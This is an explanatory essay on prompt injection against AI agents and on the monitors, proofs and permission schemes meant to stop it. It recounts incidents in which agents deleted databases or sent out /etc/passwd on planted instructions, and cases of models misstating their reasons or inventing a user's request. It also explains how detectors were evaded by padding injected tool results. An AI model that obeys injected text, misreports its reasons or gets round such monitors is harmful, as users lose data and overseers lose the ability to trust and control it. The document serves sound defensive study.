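According to Abdelwahab, Railway's API honoured the request "the same way it would for a CLI command or a CI pipeline". Whether a request comes from an agent, a developer typing a command or a script that builds and deploys software automatically, it contains a valid token and the name of an operation, and the API runs that operation.

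The token's broad scope made the mistake possible. Crane claims that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that Railway already offered narrower tokens, including one for a single project and environment, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. A token restricted to staging would have prevented the agent from deleting a production volume. It would still have allowed a mistaken deletion in staging, and a token for managing production volumes would still allow a mistaken deletion in production.

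A customer had made a similar mistake with the same command eleven days earlier. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a post on Railway's support forum, describes a database that failed to start because two volumes were attached at the same location. The customer deleted the wrong one with `volumeDelete` and lost the production data. The post doesn't mention an agent. A Railway employee replied that deletions through the API were immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions through the website's dashboard.

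After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour period to the API. A call to `volumeDelete` now performs a soft delete, so the customer can restore the volume during that time. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), published on 1 May, explains that a runaway script or an overeager agent can no longer wipe out data with one request. Railway also delayed the deletion of the backups. Its *Backups* documentation still warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, so a customer who discovers the loss too late may have no ordinary backup to restore.

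The new rule applies the same delay to every deletion. Railway's API still cannot check whether a deletion was intended, but the delay gives the customer time to notice and reverse one that wasn't.

### A dropped table

The "ticket-work" demonstration by Eve Security, a security vendor, led to a similar loss, but there the agent was following instructions in a text it had loaded. *We Asked an AI Agent to Close a Linear Ticket* (Migdal, 2026), the company's article republished by the Cloud Security Alliance, describes a developer asking Cursor to implement a ticket from Linear, a tool for tracking software work. The "ticket-work" instructions included a mandatory step to drop a table named `insurance_claims`. The agent carried out the step, which deleted the table and its contents.

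The database accepted the command because the agent's connection had permission to drop tables. Migdal points out that such permissions usually belong to a service account, which is an account for software rather than a particular person. The account does not show whether the command came from a person, a script or a language model following instructions in a file. Network segmentation would not have stopped the command if the team had deliberately connected the agent to the database for its work.

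The article doesn't report how many times Eve Security ran the test or whether the agent ever refused, so it shows that an agent can drop a table this way but not how often agents would. Migdal recommends a proxy between the agent and the database that could trace the command back to the instructions the agent had loaded. The proxy would need a record of what the agent read before it sent the command, and neither the database nor the firewall receives that record.

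## Why identical requests force a choice between two errors

The kernel, the gateway and the firewall receive the same request in case 1, where the user asked to delete `reports/2025`, and in case 2, where a web page prompted the deletion. Each control must therefore allow both deletions, including the injected one, or block both, including the one the user wanted. A short proof shows that no rule avoids both errors.

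### The proof

Let $o$ be everything a control receives about a request, such as the user ID, the path and the operation. Given $o$, the control allows the request with some probability $p$, whether it uses a fixed rule, a machine-learning model or a coin toss. A fixed rule has $p = 0$ or $p = 1$.

Suppose that a legitimate deletion and an injected one both produce $o$. The control allows each with probability $p$, because nothing in its input separates them. It therefore blocks the legitimate deletion with probability $1 - p$ and allows the injected one with probability $p$:

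$$\Pr(\text{block} \mid \text{legitimate}) + \Pr(\text{allow} \mid \text{injected}) = (1 - p) + p = 1$$

This sum would be 0 for a perfect control, but here it is always 1. A control that never blocks a legitimate deletion therefore always allows the injected one. Replacing the rule with a better-trained model doesn't help, because the model's output still depends only on $o$.

No two system calls are identical in every detail, because the kernel also has access to the time and the process ID. But these details help only if they tend to differ between legitimate and injected deletions. If both kinds of deletion happen on weekday afternoons, the time of day doesn't help to distinguish them.

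### What the errors cost

Which error to accept depends on how common injected requests are and how much damage they do. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that 1,000 identical-looking deletion requests reach the kernel and 2 of them are injected. Blocking a legitimate deletion costs 1 unit, perhaps the minute the user needs to delete the folder herself. Allowing a harmful deletion costs $C$ units. The expected total cost is

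$$2Cp + 998(1 - p)$$

| Cost of one harmful deletion ($C$) | Allow all | Allow half at random | Deny all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 599 | 998 |
| 499 | 998 | 998 | 998 |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 5,499 | 998 |

Denying every request is worthwhile only if one harmful deletion does more than 499 times as much harm as one blocked legitimate deletion. Allowing some requests at random never does less expected harm than the better of allowing all or denying all, because expected harm changes linearly as $p$ goes from 0 to 1.

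If a fraction $q$ of the requests are injected, the break-even value of $C$ is $(1 - q)/q$. This is 9 if one request in ten is injected and 999,999 if one in a million is. A company that deploys agents will rarely know $q$, and attackers can raise it by planting more hostile text.

Losing the only copy of a year's reports could easily do more harm than 499 one-minute delays, so denying all deletions can be the right policy, and this is the argument for read-only mode. A recovery period like the one Railway added to its API instead reduces $C$, which makes it less harmful to allow requests that the control can't distinguish.

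An approval prompt lets the control use the user's answer. Suppose each prompt counts as a loss of a tenth of a unit and she always answers correctly. Asking about all 1,000 deletions then results in a loss of 100 units. That is less than the loss from denying them all and, if $C$ is above 50, less than the loss from allowing them all. This assumes that she reads the 700th prompt as carefully as the first.

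### When the injected request looks different

The proof applies only if some legitimate request matches the injected one, and often none does. The user never wants her agent to delete `/etc/hosts`, so the rule that stops case 4 doesn't block anything she wants done, and neither does the read-only mount that protects `reports/2026` in case 3. But a task that involves deleting `reports/2025` requires permission to delete it, and an attacker can choose that folder as the target.

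A second objection is that a series of requests may look suspicious even if each one looks ordinary. A hostile page might cause 500 deletions in a minute, or the agent might delete a folder just after fetching a page from an unfamiliar site. A control that keeps a history can consider these requests together, which can reduce the errors considerably.

Suppose the agent fetches an outside page shortly before 10% of legitimate deletions and 90% of injected ones. A rule that blocks deletions after a fetch would block 10% of the legitimate deletions and miss 10% of the injected ones, so the two error rates sum to 0.2 instead of 1. Among the 1,000 requests above, it would block about 100 legitimate deletions and stop 1.8 injected ones on average. The rule has a lower expected loss than allowing everything once $C$ exceeds about 55. Above about 4,500, denying everything has the lowest expected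 loss of the three, because the rule misses some attacks.

Statisticians have a general formula for this. Let $P$ be the probability distribution of observations from legitimate requests and $Q$ the distribution from injected ones. The smallest possible sum of the two error rates is

$$1 - \text{TV}(P, Q)$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any set of observations. It is 0 when the distributions are the same, which brings back the original proof, and 0.8 in the example with fetched pages.

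An attacker who knows about such a rule can try to make the distributions more alike, for example by requesting one deletion instead of 500 or telling the agent to finish its summary first. Some legitimate tasks also produce the suspicious pattern. If the user asks the agent to read a clean-up page and delete the folder it names, the agent fetches a page and then deletes a folder, just as in case 2. The proof then applies again, with $o$ standing for the whole history.

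### When the agent itself cannot tell

Agents have more information than the kernel, but they can face the same choice. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) proves a version of the trade-off in which the observation is everything available to the agent when it decides, including its conversation history, its memory and the results of any checks. One of the paper's examples is an email that asks for a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. The text is the same whether or not the approval is real, so an agent that disregards all such statements will also disregard genuine approvals.

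Their model separates verified from unverified information. Let $w$ be the true state of the world and $V$ the set of checks the agent can run. After running them, the agent observes

$$O_V(w) = (z_V(w), u_V(w))$$

where $z_V(w)$ is the verified evidence and $u_V(w)$ is whatever remains unverified. An action $a$ is either appropriate in state $w$ or not, and the agent may have no way to find out which. The agent's policy $\pi_V(o, a)$ gives the probability that it carries out $a$ after observing $o$.

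The theorem concerns a pair of states. In $w^+$ the action is appropriate. In $w^-$ it is inappropriate, and an attacker could have produced the unverified information by changing only the inputs under the attacker's control, without contradicting the verified evidence. The agent observes the same thing in both states, so $O_V(w^+) = O_V(w^-)$. For every such pair and every policy,

$$\pi_V(O_V(w^-), a) + \bigl(1 - \pi_V(O_V(w^+), a)\bigr) = 1$$

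The first term is the probability of carrying out the attack, and the second is the probability of blocking the appropriate action. As in the proof above, equal observations lead to equal probabilities, so at least one of the errors has a probability of one half or more. A deterministic policy is certain to make one of them.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian work with emails, but their definitions also fit case 5, where the user tells the agent to do the clean-up described in ticket 41. Suppose the ticket says to delete `reports/2026`. In $w^+$, the user's colleague wrote that, while in $w^-$ the colleague wrote `reports/2025` and an attacker changed the year. If the ticketing system keeps no reliable record of edits, the agent reads the same ticket in both states, so no policy can always delete the folder in $w^+$ and always keep it in $w^-$.

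Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state that the theorem does not prove that such a pair of states exists in every deployment. Whether one exists depends on what the agent can verify, what the attacker can control and which norm decides whether an action is appropriate. Added verification can remove a pair. For example, if the ticketing system kept a trustworthy edit log and the agent checked it, the two versions of case 5 would produce different observations and the theorem would no longer apply to them.

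A corollary shows that if some action has an indistinguishable pair under every available set of checks, the trade-off persists whichever checks the defender chooses. Whether real deployments meet this condition is an open question that mathematics can't settle. The paper's abstract suggests that an adversary can always construct a misleading context, which is a stronger claim than the theorem. The paper supports this claim with experiments on email assistants and other agents, and with an informal argument that attackers can invent an open-ended range of contexts while each verification method covers only some of them.

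In the running example, however, the condition clearly holds for the kernel, which cannot distinguish cases 1 and 2 because it never receives the user's message. A check inside the agent program can distinguish them because it has access to the message, which shows that the user asked only for a summary in case 2. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian do not compare layers of a computer system, but the comparison follows from their definitions. Moving a check can therefore remove some indistinguishable pairs without any new evidence about the outside world, although case 5 may remain ambiguous wherever the check runs.

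### What a monitor of one run can enforce

More information about a request does not help enforce every policy, because some policies depend on more than one run of a program. Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) studies mechanisms that monitor a program's steps and stop the program before it breaks a rule. Firewalls, security kernels and most other operating system protections belong to this class. These mechanisms have no information about what the program would have done in a different run.

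Write $\sigma$ for one run, meaning a sequence of steps, and $\Pi$ for the set of runs that a program can produce. Schneider showed that such a monitor can enforce a policy $\mathcal{P}$ only if it has the form

$$\mathcal{P}(\Pi): \quad \forall \sigma \in \Pi,\ \hat{\mathcal{P}}(\sigma)$$

Here $\hat{\mathcal{P}}$ is a test that each run passes or fails independently of other runs. Because the monitor has no access to later steps, a run that has failed must stay failed whatever happens next. Any run that fails must also do so after a finite number of steps, or the monitor would have no point at which to stop it. Policies that meet all these conditions are called safety properties, which means they require that some particular bad thing never happens.

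Access control is a safety property because the bad thing it rules out is an attempt at a forbidden operation. Rules about sequences can be safety properties too. Schneider gives the example of a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs to remember only whether the program has read a file, and if it has, the monitor stops the program when it tries to send a message. Basin et al. (2012), who refined Schneider's framework, also say that a monitor can enforce access rules based on a program's history. A rule against deletions after a page fetch has the same form, so a monitor could enforce it, but would make the errors calculated above.

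By contrast, a single run of a program can't show whether the program obeyed a ban on information flow. Suppose a program holds a secret number and prints 7. To tell whether the output reveals anything about the secret, an observer has to know what the program would have printed if the secret had been different, and the run that printed 7 doesn't contain that information. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) develops a theory of policies that apply to sets of runs, and concludes that information flow concerns "correlations between (not within) executions".

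A monitor can still enforce a stricter rule in place of such a policy, such as stopping the program from printing anything once it has read the secret. But a stricter rule also stops harmless runs, and in the extreme case it permits no runs at all. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applies this limit to the guards that screen AI agents' actions. Other researchers have shown that monitors able to suppress or insert actions, instead of only halting a program, can enforce some policies beyond safety properties, but these monitors still observe one run at a time.

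Some useful checks on an agent are still possible under Schneider's limit. The rule "delete only folders that the user named in her message" is a safety property if the record of the run includes her message, since each run can then be judged on its own. The kernel can't enforce this rule because it lacks the message, but a monitor with access to the conversation could. The monitor would block the deletion in case 2 without having to show that the page caused it.

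### Whether the page caused the deletion

Causation, by contrast, involves comparing two runs. *(De-)Composing Causality in Labeled Transition Systems (2016)* describes a well-known account by the philosopher David Lewis, in which a causal claim requires two possible worlds, one where both the cause and the effect occur and one where neither does. For case 2, the first world is the actual run, in which the agent read the hostile page and deleted the folder. The second is a run with the same request and the same page with the hostile instruction removed, in which the agent writes its summary and doesn't delete the folder.

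The kernel records only the first run, and its record would be the same if the agent had been going to delete the folder anyway. A monitor limited to that record therefore cannot establish that the page caused the deletion. This is an inference from Schneider's result, since his example concerns information passing between variables in a program. The two problems have the same structure, with the hostile text in place of the secret and the deletion in place of the output.

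*RAISED* (2026), a paper on training agents to resist prompt injection, uses a similar comparison to define its goal. A robust agent should behave the same in a context containing injected hostile text as in an otherwise identical clean one. Researchers who build a test have both contexts because they planted the text themselves, but a company whose agent has just read a web page has only one and must construct the other.

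*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this while the agent is working. Whenever the agent proposes a tool call, the system queries the model again with the same user request and past actions, but with rewritten tool results. The rewriting is meant to keep the facts and weaken anything that reads like an instruction. For example, it turns an order to send a report into a neutral statement that the text calls for sending one. If the second query produces no equivalent call, the system blocks the original. The second query only proposes actions, so it never changes any files.

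He and colleagues define the quantity they want to estimate as the control effect of the tool results on a call $c$:

$$\text{CE}(c) = \log p(c) - \log p^{(0)}(c)$$

Here $p(c)$ is the probability that the agent makes the call after reading the original results, and $p^{(0)}(c)$ is the probability when those results supply facts but can't otherwise steer it. Suppose a hostile page raises the probability of a deletion from 0.01 to 0.8. The control effect is then about 4.4 in natural logarithms. If the user requested the deletion, the probabilities might be 0.9 and 0.88, which gives an effect of about 0.02. These probabilities are often unavailable for commercial models, so AttriGuard checks only whether the call reappears.

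A defence called MELON makes the opposite change. According to *MetaPI* (2026), it removes the user's task, keeps the tool results and queries the model again. If the model still makes a similar call, MELON drops the call and ends the run. The deletion should not reappear in case 1, but it probably would in case 2, because the instruction is still on the page.

Testing for a cause by removing one input at a time can give the wrong answer. *Explaining Hyperproperty Violations* (2022), a paper on causes of security failures, discusses an example in which a second input takes effect once the first is gone. An agent could face the same problem if two web pages contained instructions to delete `reports/2025`. The agent would still delete it if either page were removed, so the test would wrongly rule out both pages as causes. AttriGuard rewrites all the tool results together, which should avoid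 this mistake.

He and colleagues report that no fixed attack succeeded against AttriGuard in tests on four models, and that the defence roughly doubled token use. Attacks optimised against it succeeded 6.6% of the time on Gemini 2.5. The tests excluded tasks in which the user lets text that an attacker can edit determine the whole decision, such as "Complete the to-do list in this file". Case 5 is such a task if the attacker can edit the ticket. The ticket causes the deletion whether the colleague or the attacker wrote it, so a second run without the ticket's instructions would give the same result in both cases.

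### Causation and permission

A page can also cause an action that the user did authorise. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send money to Alice without giving her account number. The agent looks the number up with a banking tool, so the transfer depends on the tool's output, but the user chose the recipient. If hostile text redirects the money to Mallory, the transfer again depends on outside text, this time without the user's permission.

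Ahad and colleagues measured how far this confuses a causal test by constructing 24 cases in which the authorised action stayed the same and only the source of one necessary value changed, from the user's message to a legitimate tool. They scored each action by how much it depended on the user's request compared with outside text. The change of source made the action look more like an attack in all 24 cases, with both scoring models. On average, it shifted the score more than replacing the authorised action with an unauthorised one did.

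The score still helped somewhat to distinguish authorised actions from unauthorised ones. With the threshold set so that it flagged no authorised actions, it missed 75% of the unauthorised ones using Llama and 62.5% using Gemma. The two error rates sum to 0.75 and 0.625, which is better than the 1 that a control gets from identical observations but far from 0. These figures are weak evidence of error rates in everyday use because they come from a small set of constructed cases with actions fixed in advance, and Ahad and colleagues had to rebuild the scoring method from its published description.

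The same study found weaker results for AttriGuard than its developers had reported. On the constructed cases, AttriGuard blocked 47.1% of authorised actions and 36.3% of unauthorised ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. It did better when Ahad and colleagues let the agent continue after a block. In live runs on 14 tasks where outside text conflicted with the user's request, the unauthorised outcome occurred in 17 of 70 runs without AttriGuard and in 2 of 70 with it.

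In those runs, AttriGuard stopped 13 unauthorised actions, and in 12 of these cases the agent went on to do what the user had asked. It also stopped 9 authorised actions, and in all 9 cases the user never got the result she had authorised.

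## What monitoring system calls can and cannot recover

AttriGuard and MELON look for the cause of an action by running the model a second time. A monitor can instead record what the agent does on the computer and match each action to the conversation that led to it. Several research groups have built such monitors for Linux with eBPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel.

### What a kernel monitor records

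eBPF stands for extended Berkeley Packet Filter, because the technology began as a way to filter network traffic. An administrator attaches a program to a hook, a point in the kernel such as the start of a system call, and the kernel runs the program whenever it reaches that point. According to *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a verifier inspects each program before it loads and rejects it unless the verifier can establish, among other things, that the program's control flow is bounded and its memory accesses are valid. Programs that pass can store data between events and send records to ordinary software for analysis.

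eBPF programs can also combine information from several events. For example, the ClawLess framework looks up the path of an open file when the agent tries to read from it, which a seccomp filter can't do. But even a complete record of system calls leaves out the purpose of an action, as these simplified examples show:

| What the agent does | What the monitor records |
|---|---|
| Sends an email | `connect` to a server's address, then `write` with encrypted data |
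| Runs a project's tests | `execve` to start Python, then `openat` on the source files |
| Deletes `reports/2025` because the user asked | `openat` on the folder, then `unlinkat` for each file and for the folder |
| Deletes `reports/2025` because a web page told it to | The same calls as for the requested deletion |

Researchers call the difference between low-level events and the task that produced them the semantic gap. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that writes a data-analysis script and a compromised agent that writes a malicious one. A monitor that records only system calls cannot distinguish the two cases.

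### How AgentSight adds the conversation

AgentSight tries to recover what system calls don't show by also capturing the agent's exchanges with the model. Encryption hides these exchanges on the network, so AgentSight attaches probes to `SSL_write` and `SSL_read`, two functions in the agent's encryption library. The probes copy outgoing text just before encryption and incoming text just after decryption. This gives the monitor the user's message, the pages the agent has read and the model's tool calls, without any change to the agent's code.

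Other eBPF programs record new processes and system calls such as `openat2`, `connect` and `execve`. An agent may start a shell that starts a compiler, so AgentSight tracks which process started which and discards events from processes that don't descend from the agent.

AgentSight then links actions to model responses. It checks whether the process descends from the agent, whether the action falls within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after the response, and whether a filename, URL or command in the response reappears in the system call. Finally, a second language model reads the combined record, explains anything suspicious and gives a confidence score.

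In case 2, where a web page prompts the deletion during a summary, such a record could link the deletion of `reports/2025` to a tool call with the same path. It would also contain the user's request for a summary.

Zheng and colleagues tested AgentSight on one prompt injection. They asked an agent to download and build a C project whose README file led to a web page with a hidden instruction. The agent followed the instruction and ran a command, disguised as a build step, that sent `/etc/passwd`, which lists the computer's user accounts, to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model flagged the actions, with high confidence, as inconsistent with the agent's stated goal.

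This shows that the method can work, but one attack is too few to estimate a detection rate, and Zheng and colleagues report no false-alarm rate. Sending a list of accounts to a stranger is also much easier to recognise as unrelated to a build than deleting one folder too many during a clean-up. The record that the second model analysed ended with the file transfer, so its warning came too late to prevent the loss.

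The other two case studies concerned reliability. AgentSight detected an agent that kept repeating a failed web search and revealed delays among six coding agents competing for the same files.

The monitoring adds little running time. Zheng and colleagues measured slowdowns of 3.4%, 4.9% and 0.4% on three programming tasks, an average of 2.9%. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) later reported slowdowns of 4.5%, 2.5% and 1.7% on similar tasks, also averaging 2.9%.

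AgentSight needs Linux and administrator rights. Some agents include the encryption library in their own program file, so the monitor must find that file before attaching its probes. According to the AgentSight documentation, recent versions support several agents, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI.

### Following an action through files

More seriously, AgentSight can lose track of actions that happen later or in an unrelated process. Bao and colleagues describe an agent that writes a malicious script and schedules it to run every hour. The system's scheduler, which doesn't descend from the agent, starts the script an hour later, long after AgentSight's time window has closed.

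AgentLoupe deals with this by labeling each exchange with the model. eBPF programs attach the label to the process that acts on the exchange, and the label then passes to any file that process writes and any process that later opens the file. In a test of the scheduled script, AgentLoupe traced the script's network connection back to the exchange in which the agent wrote it. In another test, one session planted an instruction in `AGENTS.md`, a file of standing instructions for agents, and a later session ran the command in that instruction. AgentLoupe linked the two sessions through the file.

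Bao and colleagues' system slowed tasks by 4.5% to 8.0%, and they haven't measured how often its labels spread too far or miss a connection. Cui and colleagues' Agent-Warden also tracks influence through files, with a slowdown of 0.2% to 3.5%, but they deliberately don't try to recover the purpose of an action. When a process started by the agent ends, Agent-Warden marks its parent as influenced even if no data passed between them.

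Even a correct label identifies only the exchange that led to an action. In case 2, that exchange contains both the user's request and the hostile page, so an investigator still has to work out which one the agent was following. Bao and colleagues similarly describe writing to the scheduler's configuration file as "benign or malicious only relative to the request that prompted it".

### When the model gives the wrong reason

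Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor could compare each action with that reasoning. But a misled model may describe the attacker's goal as a necessary part of the user's task.

*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) describes several successful attacks. In one, Claude Sonnet 3.7 was asked to collect negative reviews from a website where the attacker had planted a fake terms-and-conditions notice. The model reasoned that it needed to click the notice's button to reach the full reviews, and did so. In another, R1 decided that an attacker's button would reveal the contents of an email. In a third, the model gave no reasoning, possibly because the planted text asked it to keep its narration brief.

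A model's account of the user's request can also be false. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) describes an experiment in which the user asked a small reasoning model for a haiku about a quark, while the researchers injected the concept "antibiotic". The model reasoned that the user had corrected the topic to antibiotics, although the user had never mentioned them. The experiment shows that a model can give a coherent explanation based on a request that nobody made. It did not use a hostile web page, so it doesn't show how often prompt injection has this effect.

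If a monitor checks only whether the action fits the stated reason, attacks like these will pass. The user's original message is better evidence, and AgentSight captures it. In case 2, comparing the deletion with her request for a summary would reveal the mismatch, whatever the stated reason. Case 5 stays ambiguous because the deletion fits her request, whoever wrote the path in the ticket. If the record includes the hostile page, the second model also receives the attacker's instructions and might be misled too.

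### A backstop or a set of fixed rules

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) proposes a specification for systems that check agents' actions before they run. It considers placing the check in a gateway in front of the tools, in the agent's own software, in the kernel, or in the systems of a company that hosts the agent. The kernel is the hardest to bypass because the agent's file and network operations pass through it however the agent starts them.

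Errico rates the kernel's access to context as "None". A kernel monitor can enforce rules that apply regardless of what the user wants, such as a ban on connecting to a known malicious address. It cannot determine whether a deletion is part of a request to "clean up my test data". AARM therefore treats kernel monitoring alone as insufficient for decisions that depend on context and forbids vendors from claiming compliance on that basis. It recommends a kernel monitor as a backstop to a check that can read the conversation. If an agent evades the main check by running a shell command, the monitor can still record the system calls and block any that break a fixed rule.

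AgentSight uses eBPF to recover the conversation from the encryption library. This does not contradict Errico, who objects to relying on system calls alone. AgentSight would still fall short of AARM's requirements because it analyses actions without holding them back for a decision.

ClawLess avoids the need for context by enforcing fixed rules. Lu and colleagues assume that agents will eventually become malicious and can mount sophisticated attacks on any security mechanism. ClawLess translates the operator's permissions into rules for system calls. One call can need several permissions. For example, `sendfile` copies data from a file to another file or a network connection, so the agent needs permission to read the source and to write to the destination.

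eBPF programs then check the agent's system calls against these rules, which the operator can update without stopping the agent. Scripts that the agent downloads run in a separate sandbox with fewer permissions. A persuasive web page can't change the decision, because no part of it depends on how the model or a second model interprets text. But if the rules let the agent delete `reports/2025`, they allow the injected deletion too. Lu and colleagues describe the design without testing it, so there are no figures for how many attacks it stops or how much useful work it blocks.

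### Looking for unusual behaviour

Anomaly detection compares an agent's actions with a record of normal behaviour, and works best when the agent repeats the same procedure. *TraceAegis* (2025) describes a test at a technology company, where an agent normally completed five steps in a fixed order. A planted instruction made the agent postpone the step that verified code by running it, which led to incomplete or corrupted reports. A detector that had learned the usual order could flag this change.

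General-purpose agents have no such fixed order, and a clean-up that the user requested can involve as many deletions as an attack.

False alarms are a serious problem when attacks are rare. Let $\pi$ be the fraction of sessions that an attacker has hijacked, $r$ the fraction of those that the detector flags, and $f$ the fraction of harmless sessions it flags. The fraction of alerts that are correct, called precision, is

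$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi)f}$$

In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested detectors that examine tool calls, which carry more meaning than system calls. They used two sets of agent sessions, the artificially generated AgentDrift and the recorded AgentDojo. They also tested AlignmentCheck, which asks a language model whether each action serves the user's request. The last two columns below apply the detectors' error rates to 1,000 sessions, 20 of them hijacked.

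| Detector | Test set | Hijacked sessions flagged | Harmless sessions flagged | Correct alerts | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of tool calls and general behaviour | AgentDrift | 68.2% | 4.5% | 14 | 44 |
| Number of calls to each tool and general behaviour | AgentDrift | 77.1% | 19.2% | 15 | 188 |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 | AgentDojo | 90.0% | 17.3% | 18 | 170 |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDojo | 88.3% | 3.8% | 18 | 37 |
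| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDrift | 87.4% | 31.3% | 17 | 307 |

In all five rows, false alerts outnumber correct ones. If attackers hijacked only 2 sessions in 1,000, the detector in the first row would raise about 45 false alerts and one or two correct ones. The results also depend heavily on the test set, as the two rows for Claude show.

Detectors can fail when an agent gets new tools. With every tool name hidden, the detector in the first row flagged 73.7% of harmless sessions, up from 4.5%. Attackers can also exploit what a detector has learned. The same detector relied partly on the length of tool results, and when Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to each injected result, it flagged no hijacked sessions. They didn't check whether agents would still follow the longer injections.

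Other studies report high false-alarm rates too. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) cites an earlier detector that flagged 66.7% of harmless data. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) tested detectors that search tool results for hostile text, and they flagged from 0% to over 90% of harmless results. One of them, ProtectAI v2, would have stopped 69.1% of harmless tasks on AgentDojo.

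### What logs can establish afterwards

Suppose the user discovers that `reports/2025` is gone. A log of system calls can show when the deletion happened and which process carried it out. The user ID doesn't show whether she or the agent deleted it, because both act under her account. A record of which process started which can link the deletion to the agent if it came from one of the agent's descendant processes. If both send the same token to a remote service, that service's log may not distinguish them. AARM would record the agent's session as well as the person and the service account behind each action.

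If the log also contains the conversation, an investigator can read the user's request, find the hostile instruction and see that the tool call came after it. This is strong circumstantial evidence of an attack, but it doesn't prove that the page caused the deletion, because it covers only one run. It also doesn't establish whether the deletion was permitted. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, likewise separates what influenced an action from what justified it. In case 5, the log could show that the agent followed ticket 41 exactly, but not who changed the year.

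An investigator also has to trust the log. Wang and colleagues found reports of tamper protection for few of the systems they surveyed. If the user can edit the log file, an agent running under her account normally can too. Errico recommends that each entry include a cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, of the previous entry, so that an entry changed later no longer matches the hash stored in the next one. This can reveal later edits, but it can't correct an entry that was false from the start, such as a model's mistaken statement that the user asked for the deletion.

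Logs that include conversations can themselves expose private information. According to the AgentSight documentation, captured data can contain prompts, responses and file paths, so users should treat the logs as sensitive.

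## Dividing the agent's authority by task

A monitor records what an agent does but does not change its permissions. Another approach is to give the agent only the permissions its current task needs, which limits the authority an attacker can misuse through an injected instruction. Computer scientists studied this kind of misuse long before language models, and the best-known account of it concerns a compiler, a program that turns source code into a form the computer can run.

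### The compiler that overwrote a billing file

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes events from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory called SYSX. A user could run it and name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics in a file in SYSX, so Tymshare gave it permission to write in that directory.

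SYSX also held the company's billing records, in a file called BILL. One user named that file as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which let it overwrite the billing records because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX.

The operating system applied its rule correctly, and the compiler wrote its output where the user asked. Hardy traces the loss to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user who ran it and the company that let it write in SYSX. The compiler had no way to specify to the operating system which authority it was using for a given write. Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy, a program that a less privileged party induces to misuse authority the program holds for someone else.

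Several repairs fail. Refusing every file name in SYSX would block users who might have a legitimate reason to send output there. Refusing only the name BILL would leave the other sensitive files in SYSX exposed, and programmers would have to update a longer list in the compiler whenever someone added another sensitive file. Tymshare introduced a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. By Hardy's last count, the rule for opening a file contained fourteen logical operators.

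Hardy's solution is the capability, an unforgeable reference that names an object and carries the right to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the output file. The compiler would never use its own authority to open a file the user had named. A user without permission to write to BILL would have no capability for that file to pass to the compiler, so the attack would fail.

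Unix already has something similar. When a user types `compiler > out.txt`, the shell opens `out.txt` under the user's own ID, and the kernel checks the user's permission then. The shell passes the compiler a reference to the open file, so the compiler never handles the file's name.

### From the compiler to the agent

An attacker who names `reports/2025` on a web page is in much the same position as the user who named BILL. The attacker can write the path but has no right to delete the folder. If the deletion tool accepted only capabilities, and the agent program created them from the user's request before the model read anything else, the path would be useless to the attacker in case 2, where the user asked only for a summary.

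This works because the decision now has an extra input:

$$\text{decide}(\text{subject}, \text{object}, \text{operation}, \text{task}) \to \{\text{allow}, \text{deny}\}$$

The requested deletion in case 1 and the injected one in case 2 have the same subject, object and operation, but they belong to different tasks. A user who switches Codex to read-only mode before asking for a summary manually matches the agent's permissions to the task. Per-task limits would do this automatically and in more detail.

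| Case | What the task needs | What the injection requests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Requested deletion | Deleting `reports/2025` | Nothing | The agent deletes the folder |
| 2. Injected deletion during a summary | Fetching a web page | Deleting `reports/2025` | Denied |
| 3. Requested deletion that an injection extends | Reading and deleting `reports/2025` | Deleting `reports/2026` | Denied if the limit names the 2025 folder, allowed if it covers all of `reports` |
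| 4. Injected deletion of a system file | Fetching a web page | Deleting `/etc/hosts` | Denied, as under ordinary permissions |
| 5. Deletion that a ticket describes | Reading ticket 41 and deleting the folder it names | Deleting the folder an attacker wrote in the ticket | Depends on how the limit is set |

In case 5, a limit that covers all of `reports` allows the attacker's choice of path as well as the colleague's. A narrower limit can't be set until something has read the ticket, and by then the attacker may have changed the path used to set it.

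Capabilities also protect an agent less than they protect the compiler. The compiler's code determines which capability it uses for which purpose, so the statistics always go to the statistics file. In an agent, the model holds every capability for the task and chooses when to use each one.

Suppose the user asks the agent to delete `reports/2025` after checking that the archive contains a copy of every file. The task requires a capability to delete that folder. An attacker claims in a note in the folder that someone has already checked the archive, so the agent skips the check and deletes the only copies. The agent used the capability the task required on the folder the user named, but before the user's condition was met.

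A developer could prevent this attack by having ordinary software compare the two folders and issue the capability only if they match. That works for conditions that software can test, but people often use an agent because the condition, such as whether a report is still useful, takes judgement.

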